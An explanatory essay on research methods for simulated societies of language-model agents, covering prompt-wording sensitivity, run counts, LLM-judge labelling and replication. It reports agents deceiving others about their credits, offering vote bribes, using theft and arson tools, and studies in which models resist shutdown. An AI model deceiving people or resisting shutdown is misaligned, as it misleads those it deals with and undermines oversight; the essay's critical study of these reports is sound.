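The follow-up repeated the layout test in the echo chamber, with the agents' profiles written as bullets or as prose. With prose profiles, GPT-5.2's assortativity was 0.194 lower than with bullets, a bigger change than the 0.145 difference between the least and most sorted networks in May. So for this model, an arbitrary choice of layout changed the result more than the social feature the simulation was supposed to study.

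In matched runs with different layouts, GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action 99.7% of the time but directed it at the same agent only 55% of the time. The effect of layout is smaller than the 55% suggests, because two runs with the same layout would also have differed somewhat in their targets, and because Ye and colleagues counted pairs of decisions with no target as disagreements. The difference in assortativity doesn't have this problem.

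The follow-up also undermines any ranking of models by robustness. DeepSeek was the steadiest model in the Prisoner's Dilemma when agents played each other. But in the echo chamber experiment, changing the layout raised DeepSeek's same-side share by 7 points, the largest shift in either direction among the four models. The team used a different DeepSeek version for each experiment, which may explain some of the difference.

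Two of the May results for GPT-5.2 did not replicate in October. In May, doubling the feed from five posts to ten strengthened the echo chamber, raising assortativity by 0.030, but in October the increase was 0.001. Raising the chance that an agent becomes active from 30% to 50% made no significant difference in May but had a clear effect in October. The October tests were stricter, but this can't explain why the estimated effect of feed size almost vanished. The follow-up does not discuss the discrepancy. The same team used the same model and 30 runs per condition both times, so even a result from 30 runs needs repeating.

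### An old problem that newer models still have

Ju, Williams and colleagues at Meta had found similar problems in two older models, Llama 2 and Llama 3. Their 2024 paper, *Sense and Sensitivity*, used the models to imitate a conventional simulation in which each agent adopts the average opinion of neighbours whose opinions are close enough to its own. This rule gives a correct answer at every step, so the researchers could count the models' errors.

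They then reworded the prompt that converted an agent's text into a number. The original prompt asked whether the text supported one side, and if it didn't, the opposite side was recorded. The new prompt asked which of the two sides the text supported. In one network of 20 agents, the share of opinions assigned to the wrong side rose from 11.8% to 44.0%. In three other networks, it rose by between 3 and 14 points. Removing line breaks and apostrophes from the prompts also changed results, in one case reducing Llama 3's average error from 2.1 to 1.2 on a scale from −5 to 5.

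The reworded prompt was part of the measurement, not the agents' instructions. A society's opinions can therefore appear to change when researchers have only rephrased the question they use to measure them.

*ODD+LLM* (2026), which proposes a standard way to describe such simulations, reran the naming game of Flint Ashery and colleagues in eight versions, 20 times each. The version with first-person instructions settled on the letter M in all 20 runs, three times faster than any third-person version. So how fast a population agrees on a convention depends partly on the grammar of the instructions.

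### What counts as one observation

Agents in the same run influence one another, so 1,000 agents in one simulation don't make a large sample. In the naming game, all 24 agents end up with the same letter, so a run that settles on M counts as one outcome, not 24 votes for M. Statisticians call the run the *unit of analysis*, the thing to count.

A standard formula shows how much the agents in a run add. If each run has *m* agents and the study has *N* agents in total, the effective sample size is

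N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ measures how much more alike two agents from the same run are than two agents from different runs. If ρ is 0, every agent counts in full. If it is 1, as in the naming game once everyone agrees, the effective sample size is just the number of runs.

Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, tested how interaction changes agents that start as copies of one model. Groups of eight agents received private briefings on how to divide a budget. Some groups then talked for 30 rounds, and others didn't talk. Before and after, every agent answered an unrelated ten-question personality test. Answers shifted more among the agents that had talked. The extra shift was about 0.9 points summed over five personality traits, or 0.18 points per trait on a five-point scale, and it was nearly the same in two scenarios.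 The researchers conclude that each interacting population is one replicate, however many agents it contains.

The conclusion is right, but the experiment supports it less well than the title suggests. In a control condition, agents wrote private reflections instead of talking, with the same number of calls to the model. They still showed about three-quarters of the extra shift, and the remainder could be chance. Most of the shift may therefore come from producing a lot of text about a budget, whether or not the agents talk to each other. A shift also doesn't show dependence, since eight agents can all change their answers independently. ρ measures dependence more directly. Zheng and colleagues estimated it at between −0.08 and 0.13, with the highest value in a condition without interaction. At that value, 40 agents in five runs gave about as much information as 21 independent ones.

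Personality tests are an easy case, however, because the agents never discussed their personalities. Agents are probably much less independent in the behaviour that makes headlines, such as arson and retaliation. Flora burned Kade's house and Kade stole from Flora in response, so their crimes aren't separate evidence of how often agents turn to crime.

Separate runs may share parts of their setup. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), a study of how agents' opinions become alike, combined three models, four topics and three seeds into 36 cases. The seed fixed the population and the network, so cases with the same seed were not independent. The researchers therefore interpret their tests as evidence of consistency across these cases, not as evidence that the results generalise.

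### How many runs does a claim need?

One run can show that something is possible, but it takes many more to show that it is rare. In the Emergence World study, Akkil and colleagues published one run of the Claude town, and it had no crimes. If each such run has probability *p* of at least one crime and runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs are all free of crime is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

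| Runs, all without a crime | Upper bound on the chance of a crime in a run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |

The published run of the Claude town is compatible with crime in nearly every such town. Even ten peaceful runs would be compatible with crime in as many as one town in four. Researchers would need about 300 peaceful runs to lower that limit to 1%.

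Counting actions instead would overstate the evidence. Kade took 1,826 actions in the Claude town without a crime, and the same formula would put the chance of a crime at no more than 0.16% per action. But all those actions took place in one town, and Kade did commit crimes in the mixed world.

Comparing two conditions also takes several runs of each. Suppose a researcher has three runs with one model and three with another, and every run in the first group has more crimes than any run in the second. There are 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three, and two of them put the three runs with the most crimes in the same group. Chance alone would produce such a result 10% of the time, as Zheng and colleagues point out about their own smaller tests. With five runs in each group, the figure falls to 0.8%. With one run in each group, it is 100%, because one run will always have more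 crimes unless the two tie.

This calculation uses only the ranking of the runs, so 683 crimes against none counts the same as two against none. A very large gap is better evidence, but only if we know how much runs of the same town usually differ. The unpublished runs of Emergence World matter so much because they could help show this.

Studies with few runs often also measure many things, which makes chance results more likely. *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (2026) compared three ways of governing a group of agents, with five runs of each. On four measures, every run under the strictest system scored above every run under the loosest. Chance alone would separate two groups of five runs this completely about 0.8% of the time. Correcting for the study's 15 comparisons raises that figure to 12%, well above the usual 5% threshold. The differences were so large that they are probably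 real, but with only five runs per system, even complete separation can't pass the threshold after this correction.

Reports should make such problems visible. Researchers who follow *ODD+LLM* should report the number of runs and, separately, the unit over which they calculated variation, so that readers can tell a study with one run from one that doesn't give the number. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), a simulation of how moral types evolve, is a good example. Its researchers ran the basic version eight times and each of three variants four times, and they list which types survived in each run. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* goes further and compares its 30 runs with 30 separate months of activity on Voat, a real forum, which gives a range of outcomes for the real forum too. Such reporting doesn't help if researchers choose which runs to show.

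### More runs do not replace more wordings

Repeating a simulation shows how much its result varies by chance, while rewording the prompt shows how much the result depends on the wording. Someone who ran only the prose persona 30 times would report that GPT-5.2 agents cooperate 98% of the time, and someone who ran only the bulleted one 30 times would report 23%. Both results would be well replicated, so neither researcher would have reason to suspect that another layout gives a different answer. Dividing the 30 runs into ten per layout would have revealed the problem.

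Testing two wordings may not be enough. In the hospital experiment, three of Terra's four wordings gave the same result, so a researcher who picked two of the four at random would have had an even chance of missing the exception. Ye and colleagues recommend testing several reasonable alternatives, starting with the parts of the prompt most likely to affect the claim. They also recommend testing models from several companies before making a claim about "LLM agents" in general.

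Repeating runs and testing different wordings costs money. *SocioVerse2* (2026) ran each of its long economic forecasts only once and explains that repeating them would exceed a typical research budget. That is a fair reason and worth disclosing, but the forecasts still have no measured spread. Ye and colleagues argue that the amount of testing should depend on the claim, ranging from a modest check for a study that only suggests a hypothesis to the most testing for one that recommends a policy.

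Researchers can often afford more runs by making each one shorter. In the Grok town, five agents had committed violations by the end of the first day. Thirty one-day runs would cost about as much as two 15-day runs and would show whether early crime is typical of that town. The researchers could also vary how the same job descriptions are laid out across the runs. Short runs would miss slow developments such as Mira's vote, but they would test the claim about crime much better than one long run.

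### Is every method this sensitive?

All empirical methods depend on design choices. Conventional simulations depend on their starting conditions, and experiments on people depend on who takes part and how the researchers measure the outcome. Ye and colleagues accept this, but argue that other fields have routines for dealing with it. Social scientists, for example, use *multiverse analysis*, which repeats an analysis under many reasonable combinations of choices and reports all the results. Simulations with language models need similar routines, and they have an additional source of variation because every instruction could have been worded differently. The team proposes an audit card for recording such tests.

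The reply is persuasive, though people are sensitive to wording too. In an experiment by the psychologist Varda Liberman and colleagues, people cooperated about twice as often in a Prisoner's Dilemma called the "Community Game" as in the same game called the "Wall Street Game". GPT-5.2's response to the words "fairly" and "exploit" seems ordinary by comparison. But those words and names carry meaning, and a psychologist could have predicted the direction of the effect, whereas no theory predicts 98% cooperation from a paragraph, 23% from a list and 97% from a table.

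A study that finds such an effect can still accurately report that GPT-5.2 agents cooperated under one layout and not under another. That finding is useful to people who write prompts for agents, but it doesn't justify a headline about whether AI agents are cooperative.

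## Who decided that it was a crime, a lie or a religion?

Repeated runs and reworded prompts can show that a count is stable, but not that its label is accurate. The log of an agent society contains tool calls and messages. Somebody has to sort these into categories such as crime, deception or religion, which social scientists call *coding*. Designers often do part of this coding before the simulation starts, when they name the tools.

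### From a tool call to a crime wave

In Emergence World, the closing of a building became a crime in four steps:

1. The designers wrote a function that shuts a building for four hours and forces everyone out. They named it "arson_building".
2. An agent's model produced that name, so the harness ran the function and added a row to the log.
3. The researchers counted the row as a crime, because the tool was one of three that they had classed as criminal.
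4. The company published the total, and the Guardian reported an "arson spree".

Nobody had to look at why the agent acted or whom it harmed. If the designers had named the function "close_building", the station would have stayed shut for just as long, but the same log would have supported a headline such as "AI agents keep shutting the police station".

But the neutral headline omits the prohibition. The agent shut a building for four hours, using a tool that the designers had described to it as criminal, and an accurate account needs both facts.

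What a category includes matters as much as what it is called. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) rebuilt the town from the published prompts and logs and filled it with Grok agents. They counted the use of four tools as crimes, adding intimidation to the three in Emergence AI's paper. Across the 21 runs of their first study, almost all the crimes were intimidation. The intimidation tool takes a target and a message, so most of these crimes were threatening remarks. Under Emergence AI's definition, nearly all of them would drop out of the count without any change in what the agents did.

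### What happens when researchers change the names

Renaming an action after the run affects only readers, but renaming it beforehand can also change the behaviour, because the name is part of the model's input. Ye and colleagues saw this effect when they described the choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma in terms of fairness and exploitation.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) varied whether the prompt named the experiment. In the Asch conformity test, everyone else in a group gives the same wrong answer to an easy question about the lengths of lines, and the researcher watches whether the participant goes along. gpt-oss-120B conformed in none of 120 trials when the prompt didn't name the test, and in 83% of trials when it did. Two Llama models hardly ever conformed with either prompt. A researcher who saw only the 83% might have coded it as yielding to social pressure, but both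 versions included the unanimous majority.

Labels on agents can have a similar effect. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), agents formed no factions without labels, but when they had visible labels they formed factions based on them, even if the labels were false or just colours such as teal and coral.

*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) replaced the names of 15 tools with codes from "tool_00" to "tool_14" and kept their descriptions. One small model, Qwen 3 4B, still chose the right tool every time, while the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 4B fell from 100% to 80%. The experiment tested whether models could choose the right tool, not whether they would be tempted to use one, and none of the tools represented a crime.

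A test in Emergence World would have to vary the tool's name and the prohibition separately. Some agents would get the tool as "arson_building" and others as "close_building", each with and without a sentence forbidding its use. If agents used the tool more under the bland name, the word "arson" had deterred them; if they used it less, the word had encouraged them to act as arsonists.

### A religion made of keywords

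Zhang and colleagues categorized what happened on Moltbook after the event, giving each of their keyword counts a "human parallel". They labeled mentions of religion "Organized belief", 99,952 mentions of governance "Political systems", and 74,138 mentions of conflict "War & argument". These labels go far beyond what a keyword count can show.

The researchers caught one misleading count themselves. They found cryptocurrency terms in 55.5% of posts, but one of the terms was "MOLT", which is also part of the platform's name and appeared in 44,094 posts. Without "MOLT", the share could be as low as 23%. Repetition can also distort the counts, because 51.2% of comments were exact duplicates and one text appeared 10,637 times. Any keyword in that text would add 10,637 mentions to its category.

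Researchers also define "norm" in different ways. They usually say that a norm has emerged once a set proportion of the population adopts a behaviour, and according to *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026), their thresholds range from 35% to 100%. If half the agents in a town queue for the library, queuing counts as a norm under some of these thresholds but not others. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) argues that shared behaviour isn't sufficient, because a norm also depends on what the members of a group expect of one another. For example, everyone might carry an umbrella on a wet day, but that isn't a norm if nobody would disapprove of someone who didn't.

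### Emergence World's deception audit

Emergence World had no "lie" tool, so the researchers needed another way to find lies. They used an *LLM judge*, a language model that labels the data. Gemini 2.5 Flash read all 70,489 logged actions in batches of 50 and flagged 81 as deception. Akkil and colleagues then checked every flag against the credit ledger, the votes and the action log.

| World | Flags | Confirmed | Declared experiments | False | Unverifiable |
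|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 18 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 28 | 12 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini | 16 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **81** | **39** | **11** | **14** | **17** |

Fewer than half of the flags (39) were confirmed deceptions. In 32 of these, an agent claimed to lack credits while the ledger showed that it had some. In the declared experiments, Claude agents spread false claims to see how their neighbours would respond, as part of a study they had announced in the town. The researchers leave open whether these experiments count as deception.

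Some of the actions the judge wrongly flagged were true accusations. An agent in the Gemini world complained that Anvil had stolen five credits and committed arson. The log records both, but the judge classed the complaint as fabricated. The judge had no access to the ledger, and it received actions in batches of 50, with at most 300 characters of detail on each. If the theft was in an earlier batch, the judge could not have told the true accusation from an invented one. This is the most likely explanation, though the researchers did not test it.

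Other false flags were offers to buy votes. None of the five categories in the judge's prompt covered vote-buying, so deception may have seemed the nearest fit. All four flags against Claude agents in the mixed world were for such offers. Offers can also sound worse than their results. The Grok agents made about 25 offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes, but across all five worlds the researchers could confirm only two vote trades and no completed bribe.

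The crime-free Claude world had the most confirmed deceptions, which a headline could present as hypocrisy. But its 29 flags came from about six episodes, because one false claim sent to five neighbours counted as five deceptions. Akkil and colleagues don't give the number of episodes for the other worlds, so readers can't compare the worlds by episode. The Claude world had 18 confirmed deceptions in 15 days and the Grok world had four in about four days, so both had roughly one a day.

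"Confirmed" here means that the statement was false, which is only part of what makes it a lie. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, argue that a deceiver must also privately hold an accurate view of the facts. The harness put each agent's balance in every system prompt, so the agents did have the facts. But Mira in the Grok world had about 15 credits when it announced that it was dying and begged for one, and it never used any of them to recharge. Hyland-Wood and colleagues saw agents in their rebuilt town die with credits unspent, and report the same pattern in the original logs. An agent that dies with unspent credits may have been lying about its balance, but it may also have lost track of it. That second explanation is less plausible for the Claude agents, who all recharged often enough to survive. A better test would be whether an agent used the correct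 balance in its own plans while telling others that it had nothing.

The audit also provides little evidence about lies the judge missed, because the researchers checked only the flagged actions. Failed calls to the judge left up to 200 actions in each of the Claude and Grok worlds unread and counted as innocent. The judge may also have been lenient towards the Gemini agents, which ran on a model from the same family. Checking a random sample of unflagged actions would help, but the sample would have to be large. Even if 1,000 actions contained no lies, the 95% upper bound on the rate of missed lies would be 0.3%, or about 210 across all the worlds. Sampling messages that mention credits would be more efficient.

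The audit confirms 12 deceptions in the mixed world but attributes ten to Gemini agents and three to Grok agents, which makes 13. Still, the researchers deserve credit for checking every flag and publishing the judge's mistakes, since readers would otherwise have had only the figure of 81.

### Two crime totals for one town

The judge also looked for violence, theft, arson and hoarding. Its totals for all categories are much higher than the crime counts the company reported.

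| World | Judge's total | Reported crimes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1,018 | 683 | 1.5 |
| Mixed | 600 | 352 | 1.7 |
| Grok | 414 | 183 | 2.3 |
| Claude | 29 | 0 | – |
| GPT-5-mini | 23 | 2 | 11.5 |

The Gemini world's total is 335 higher, and at most 16 of the extra violations can be deception. The rest come mainly from the judge's broader definition of a crime. It counted intimidation, failed attempts and mentions of an act, so it could count two thefts when an agent stole once and recorded the theft in its memory. Akkil and colleagues rightly prefer the count of successful tool calls.

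The judge inflated some worlds' totals more than others, which distorted comparisons between them. The Gemini world had 3.7 times as many crimes as the Grok world when counted by tool calls, but only 2.5 times as many by the judge's count. The judge's totals for the Claude and GPT-5-mini worlds also look similar, at 29 and 23 violations, but all of the violations in the Claude world were flags for deception and none of those in the GPT-5-mini world were.

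### How labelling errors become findings

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random errors, which mostly blur real differences, from systematic ones, which can distort the conclusion. The judge's errors on accusations are systematic. Suppose two towns each have 20 lies, and a judge catches them all but also flags one in five true accusations of theft. In a town without theft, there are no true accusations to flag, so the judge raises 20 flags. In a town with 200 true accusations, it raises 60. The second town looks three times as dishonest because its victims reported thefts. The audit fits this pattern, since the Claude world had no thefts or fires and no false flags.

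Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such errors lead to wrong conclusions. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as judging whether a tweet takes a political side, and had 18 models produce 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses with human labels and again with the models' labels. GPT-4o's labels showed a significant difference for 26% of the hypotheses where human labels showed none. Of the differences that were significant under human labels, GPT-4o's labels missed 32% and reversed 4%. The average of the error rates for these two kinds of hypothesis was 31% for GPT-4o and reached 50% for the smallest models.

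The risk of a wrong conclusion is far greater when a researcher wants a particular answer. By choosing among 18 models and a handful of prompts, Baumann and colleagues could produce a significant result for 94% of the hypotheses that should not have had one. With only the seven best models, they could still do so for 70%. High accuracy did not reliably prevent wrong conclusions, because a few errors in the wrong places can change a comparison. On one task, labels that scored 96% on a standard accuracy measure still led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time.

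The models in that experiment are old, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes. But *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that frontier models still disagree with one another when they label data, so the choice of judge affects which errors end up in the labels. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that an ambiguous concept shifted models' annotations by 12 to 13 points, and a change of context shifted them by 69 to 85. When a judge reads a log in batches, each action's context is the rest of its batch, so the way the log is divided could change how an action is labeled.

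Baumann and colleagues got the best protection against false discoveries by using just 100 human labels and no model labels, which gave a false-positive rate of about 10%. Such a small sample will miss many real differences, but false positives are the greater concern when a study announces something new.

### Washoe and the water bird

People also read too much into behaviour. Summerfield and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The most famous pupil was Washoe, a chimpanzee that learned 132 signs. On first seeing a swan, Washoe signed "water bird", which looked like a new compound word. But Washoe may have signed "water" and then "bird" because both were there. The trainers noted the impressive combinations but did not work out how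 often such pairs would occur by chance.

The psychologist Herbert Terrace at first believed that chimpanzees could learn language, and he recorded every exchange between a chimpanzee named Nim and its trainers. The recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realizing it. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange. Terrace proposed that Nim had learned to keep signing until a treat arrived, which was a simpler explanation than language. Funding for ape-language research collapsed after these results.

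Mira's diary entry about the "only remaining act of agency" is one striking sentence from Emergence World's log of 70,489 actions. The researchers did not report how often agents wrote equally solemn sentences and then carried on as usual. If agents did so every day, the entry is evidence of Gemini's prose style, but very weak evidence of why Mira voted as it did.

Summerfield and colleagues also describe a way to test whether a story depends on its setting. Some studies of AI scheming give a model two conflicting instructions, such as to finish a task and to let itself be shut down, and report that it sometimes resists shutdown. The researchers suggest an equivalent test in which a model is told to recommend one dessert but is given information that another is better. If its responses are just as inconsistent, the shutdown experiment has shown how models handle conflicting instructions,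 and "resisting shutdown" describes only the cover story. The equivalent for Emergence World would be a town with the same rules and payoffs but forbidden paint colours in place of fires.

They concede that the comparison with apes has limits. AI systems are getting more capable every few months, unlike the chimpanzees, so AI researchers may have good reason to publish an early warning before they have run every control. An anecdote can also reveal a risk worth studying, but they object to strong claims that rest on anecdotes alone.

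### When the human word works

Summerfield and colleagues list the "intentional stance" among the reasons people read too much into machines. Taking this stance means predicting a system's behaviour by assuming it has beliefs and goals and acts on them sensibly. Daniel Dennett, the philosopher who coined the term, thought the stance was often the right one to take. Someone playing a chess computer, for example, does better by assuming it wants to win than by trying to calculate what its circuits will do. For Dennett, this success shows that there is a real pattern in the computer's behaviour, which a person who refused to speak of goals would miss.

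The primatologist Frans de Waal made a related complaint about animal research. He used the word "anthropodenial" for the refusal to see humanlike traits in animals that have them. When two chimpanzees kiss after a fight, a cautious observer might write "mouth-to-mouth contact". Calling it "reconciliation" also predicts that former opponents will seek each other out more after a fight than at other times. De Waal and others compared contact in both situations and found that they did.

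De Waal's argument relied partly on common descent, since closely related species that behave alike probably do so for similar reasons. Language models have no such kinship with people, but they have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which is a different reason to expect human patterns in their behavior. How far those patterns extend has to be tested separately for each word, such as "crime", "lie" or "religion".

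In their second study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues partly tested whether the word "crime" fits what the agents did. If agents treat crimes as people do, the threat of punishment should reduce them. The researchers ran the rebuilt town five times under each of several systems. Without enforcement, the nine agents other than Anchor committed 39 crimes in all. They committed 18 when a reported crime had some chance of leading to punishment, and nine when the prompt announced that every reported crime would be proven. Anchor, whose job was to manufacture conflict, committed 152 crimes without enforcement and about 250 under each of the other two systems. The nine agents behaved as if deterred, but Anchor's job description explains its behaviour better than deterrence does. These results are only suggestive, because the runs were few and varied widely, and two of the three researchers designed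 the technology behind the more certain proof.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) proposes another test, which is to check whether models justify their shortcuts with the excuses that criminologists have catalogued among offenders, such as "nobody was hurt" or "the victim deserved it". Kade's message to Flora, which listed the fires before the thefts began, would fit the second excuse. A match would show that models have learned how offenders talk, but not that the excuse caused the act. Criminologists still debate whether such excuses cause people's crimes.

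Words that describe people can also fail such tests when applied to AI. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) made small changes to moral scenarios that altered their meaning. People gave an average rating of 2.56 to a person who always pays off debts "before buying things for themselves", but −0.32 to one who pays them off before buying food for their children. GPT-4o-mini rated the two almost the same, at 3.70 and 3.81. It was a small, old model, but someone who compared it with people on only the first scenario might have credited it with moral judgement.

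### How to code a log

Good coding starts with written definitions that coders then apply to every case. Emergence World had such definitions, but its label for the GPT-5-mini world was not the only doubtful one. Three worlds met the definition of "collapse" (fewer than half of the agents remaining before the end), but only the Grok world got that label. Its coders chose the single best-fitting label for each world, which left room for judgement, and they knew which model was in which world.

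It helps to describe actions plainly first and interpret them later. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) gives every step in a log one or two of 18 neutral labels before looking for problems. Fixed rules assign most labels, and an LLM judge handles only the commands that no rule covers. For Emergence World, the first pass would record "closed a building" or "took credits without consent", and any judgment about which of these were crimes would come in a second pass.

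Coders should not know which model or character they are reading about, since anyone who expects Grok to be violent may read a joke as a threat. LLM judges need the same precaution. In *Structured but Fragile* (2026), LLM judges rated strategies for defending a computer network. In the worst case, a poor strategy labeled "optimal defender" outscored the best strategy.

At least two coders should work independently, and the report should say how far they agreed beyond chance. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa,

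κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance. Suppose two coders read 1,000 messages. They both call the same five messages lies, and each calls ten others lies that the other coder does not. They agree on 98% of the messages, but because lies are rare, they would agree on 97% by chance. Kappa is only 0.32. Even a high kappa doesn't make the label right, because two coders who both mistake accusations for lies will agree perfectly.

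Finally, each label needs a plain rival, along with an observation that would favour the label over it.

| Label | Plain rival | What would favour the label |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | The agent made a false statement | It used the true figure in its own plans at the time |
| Religion | The agent wrote text with religious words | It kept up a practice that cost it something, without a prompt |
| Romance | The agent chose "romantic partner" from a list | It favoured the partner even after the label was removed |
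| Retaliation | The agent stole from someone | It stole only from those who had harmed it |

Making agents give something up to act is especially useful for telling the two apart. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) points out that earlier experiments on favouritism among language models let agents reward their own group without giving anything up, which makes loyalty hard to distinguish from a habit of picking the familiar name. By the table's standard, "retaliation" is a fair word for Kade's thefts from Flora, unless Kade also steals from someone harmless in further runs.

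## What was left out, and was the test fixed in advance?

A label can be accurate and still mislead if researchers chose the run, the episode or the measure after seeing the results. A simulated town whose agents traded, voted, quarrelled and prayed could support dozens of headlines, and readers see only the one somebody picked. Psychologists learned how much harm such choices can do when they began repeating experiments from their own field.

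### Why psychology's results failed to repeat

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of about 270 researchers, reported the results of repeating 100 studies from three psychology journals. Of the original studies, 97% had found a statistically significant effect, meaning a result so strong that chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. Only 36% of the repeats did, and the effects were about half as large. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) cites these figures as a warning to people who experiment on language models. The New York Times (2026) gives a success rate of 39%, which is the share of repeats that the teams running them judged successful.

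Fraud probably explains few of these failures. Selection can produce them even if every experiment is honest. Suppose psychologists test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are true, and their experiments detect a true effect half the time. They get 50 correct positive results, plus 45 false ones because 5% of the 900 wrong ideas pass by chance. If journals publish only positive results, 45 of the 95 published findings are false, and nobody sees the 905 experiments that found nothing. The published effects are also too large on average, because a small experiment reaches significance mainly when luck has inflated its result.

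Researchers can also be selective within a study. In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn generated thousands of random data sets with no real effect. They analysed these using four kinds of flexibility common in psychology at the time, and counted how often they could report a significant result.

| Freedom | False positives | Equivalent in an agent society |
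|---|---|---|
| Choose between two related measures | 9.5% | Report thefts or all crimes, whichever differs more |
| Add ten people per group if the first test fails | 7.7% | Add runs if the first batch shows nothing |
| Adjust for gender, or look for effects that vary with it | 11.7% | Adjust for the agents' jobs, or don't |
| Drop one of three groups, or don't | 12.6% | Leave out one of three models, or don't |
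| All four together | 60.7% | All four together |

The same psychologists demonstrated this with a real experiment. Students who heard the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" turned out to be nearly a year and a half younger than students who heard another song, after the psychologists adjusted for the ages of the students' fathers. The reported numbers were all accurate, but the psychologists initially left out a third group of students and the other measures they had collected.

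A researcher can make this mistake with a single analysis and no intention to cheat. In *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2013), the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken imagine a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a maths problem when it is about health care or about the military. If the effect appears only among men, the researcher can say that men are more ideological, and can find another explanation if it appears only among women. The researcher runs one test but would have run a different one if the data had looked different, so the 5% false-positive rate no longer holds. Someone who decides to measure religion after noticing a lot of praying in an agent town's log is in the same position.

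### What the newest replications add

SCORE, the largest recent project, involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports the project's retests of 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. Reviewers checked the plans in advance, and the typical retest was almost certain to detect an effect of the original size. The researchers found a significant effect in the original direction for 55.1% of the claims and, counting each paper equally, for 49.3% of the papers.

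Part of this shortfall depends on how success is defined. The researchers also applied thirteen measures of success to the same data and got rates between 28.6% and 74.8%. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, reports that one original study and one retest often provide too little information to tell whether the claim was right. Combining each pair with methods that correct for bias in the original gave evidence of an effect in 59.2% to 81.3% of cases. A failed retest is therefore a reason to lower confidence in a claim, but it often doesn't prove the claim false.

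Independent researchers often get different answers from the same data. In another part of SCORE, more than 450 researchers reanalysed the data behind one claim from each of 100 papers. *Same Data, Divergent Results* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a research blog's summary of the study, reports that 74% of the reanalyses led to the original conclusion, but only 34% produced nearly the same effect size. The average effect was 0.73 in the original papers and 0.49 in the reanalyses. The effects may have been smaller because these researchers had no stake in the original result.

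Repeating a study's original analysis can also fail. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes 67 attempts to recompute the results of 64 recent articles in a leading journal. Teams fully succeeded 58.2% of the time when they started from the final data set, but only 28.4% of the time when they started from the raw data, because the original researchers had made many decisions about cleaning and excluding data in between. In an agent society, the log is the raw data and the table of crimes results from a similar series of decisions, so a company that releases only the table withholds the part of the analysis that is hardest to reconstruct.

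### Twenty measures, twenty runs

The more things a researcher measures, the more likely a false alarm becomes, even if nobody adjusts anything afterwards. Suppose two versions of a town don't really differ, and a researcher compares them on 20 independent measures, such as thefts, votes, friendships and mentions of God. Each test at the 5% level has a 95% chance of correctly finding no difference. The chance that all 20 find no difference is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. With five measures that chance is 23%, and with ten it is 40%.

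Measures from the same town are usually related, which lowers these figures somewhat. But comparing five models with one another takes ten tests per measure, so two measures are enough to reach 20. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a difference then counts as significant only if chance would produce it less than 0.25% of the time. Readers can apply this correction only if they know how many tests the researchers ran, including any that went unreported.

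The same arithmetic applies to runs. An event that happens in one run in 20 has a 64% chance of happening at least once in 20 runs. A company could run its town 20 times and publish an accurate account of the one run with a coup, leaving out the 19 without one. Akkil and colleagues call the runs they published from Emergence World "representative", but readers can't check that without seeing the other runs.

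Long transcripts make it easy to find a striking episode in even a single run. Suppose an agent's vote for its own removal, like Mira's, has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring at each of the 70,489 actions logged in Emergence World. About 7% of logs that long would contain such a vote. But a reader looking for a story could also pick out a prophecy, a hunger strike, a wedding or a coup. If there are 100 such possibilities, all independent and equally rare, the chance of finding at least one is 99.9%, even though nobody could have predicted Mira's vote in particular.

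### Searching for a prompt that works

The cost of recruiting and paying participants limits how many versions of an experiment a researcher can try with people. With language models, as Vaccaro points out, another version takes seconds and costs pennies, and there are more versions to choose from. A researcher can change the model, the wording, the temperature, the rule for unreadable answers and the measure, then report only one combination.

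Vaccaro demonstrated this with anchoring, people's tendency to let an irrelevant number pull their estimates towards it. Across 2,430 versions of the experiment on language models, results ranged from strong anchoring, through none, to strong anchoring in the wrong direction. A researcher could pick three models that agree and report that the effect is consistent across models. This would look like a robustness check, but most of the other versions would contradict it.

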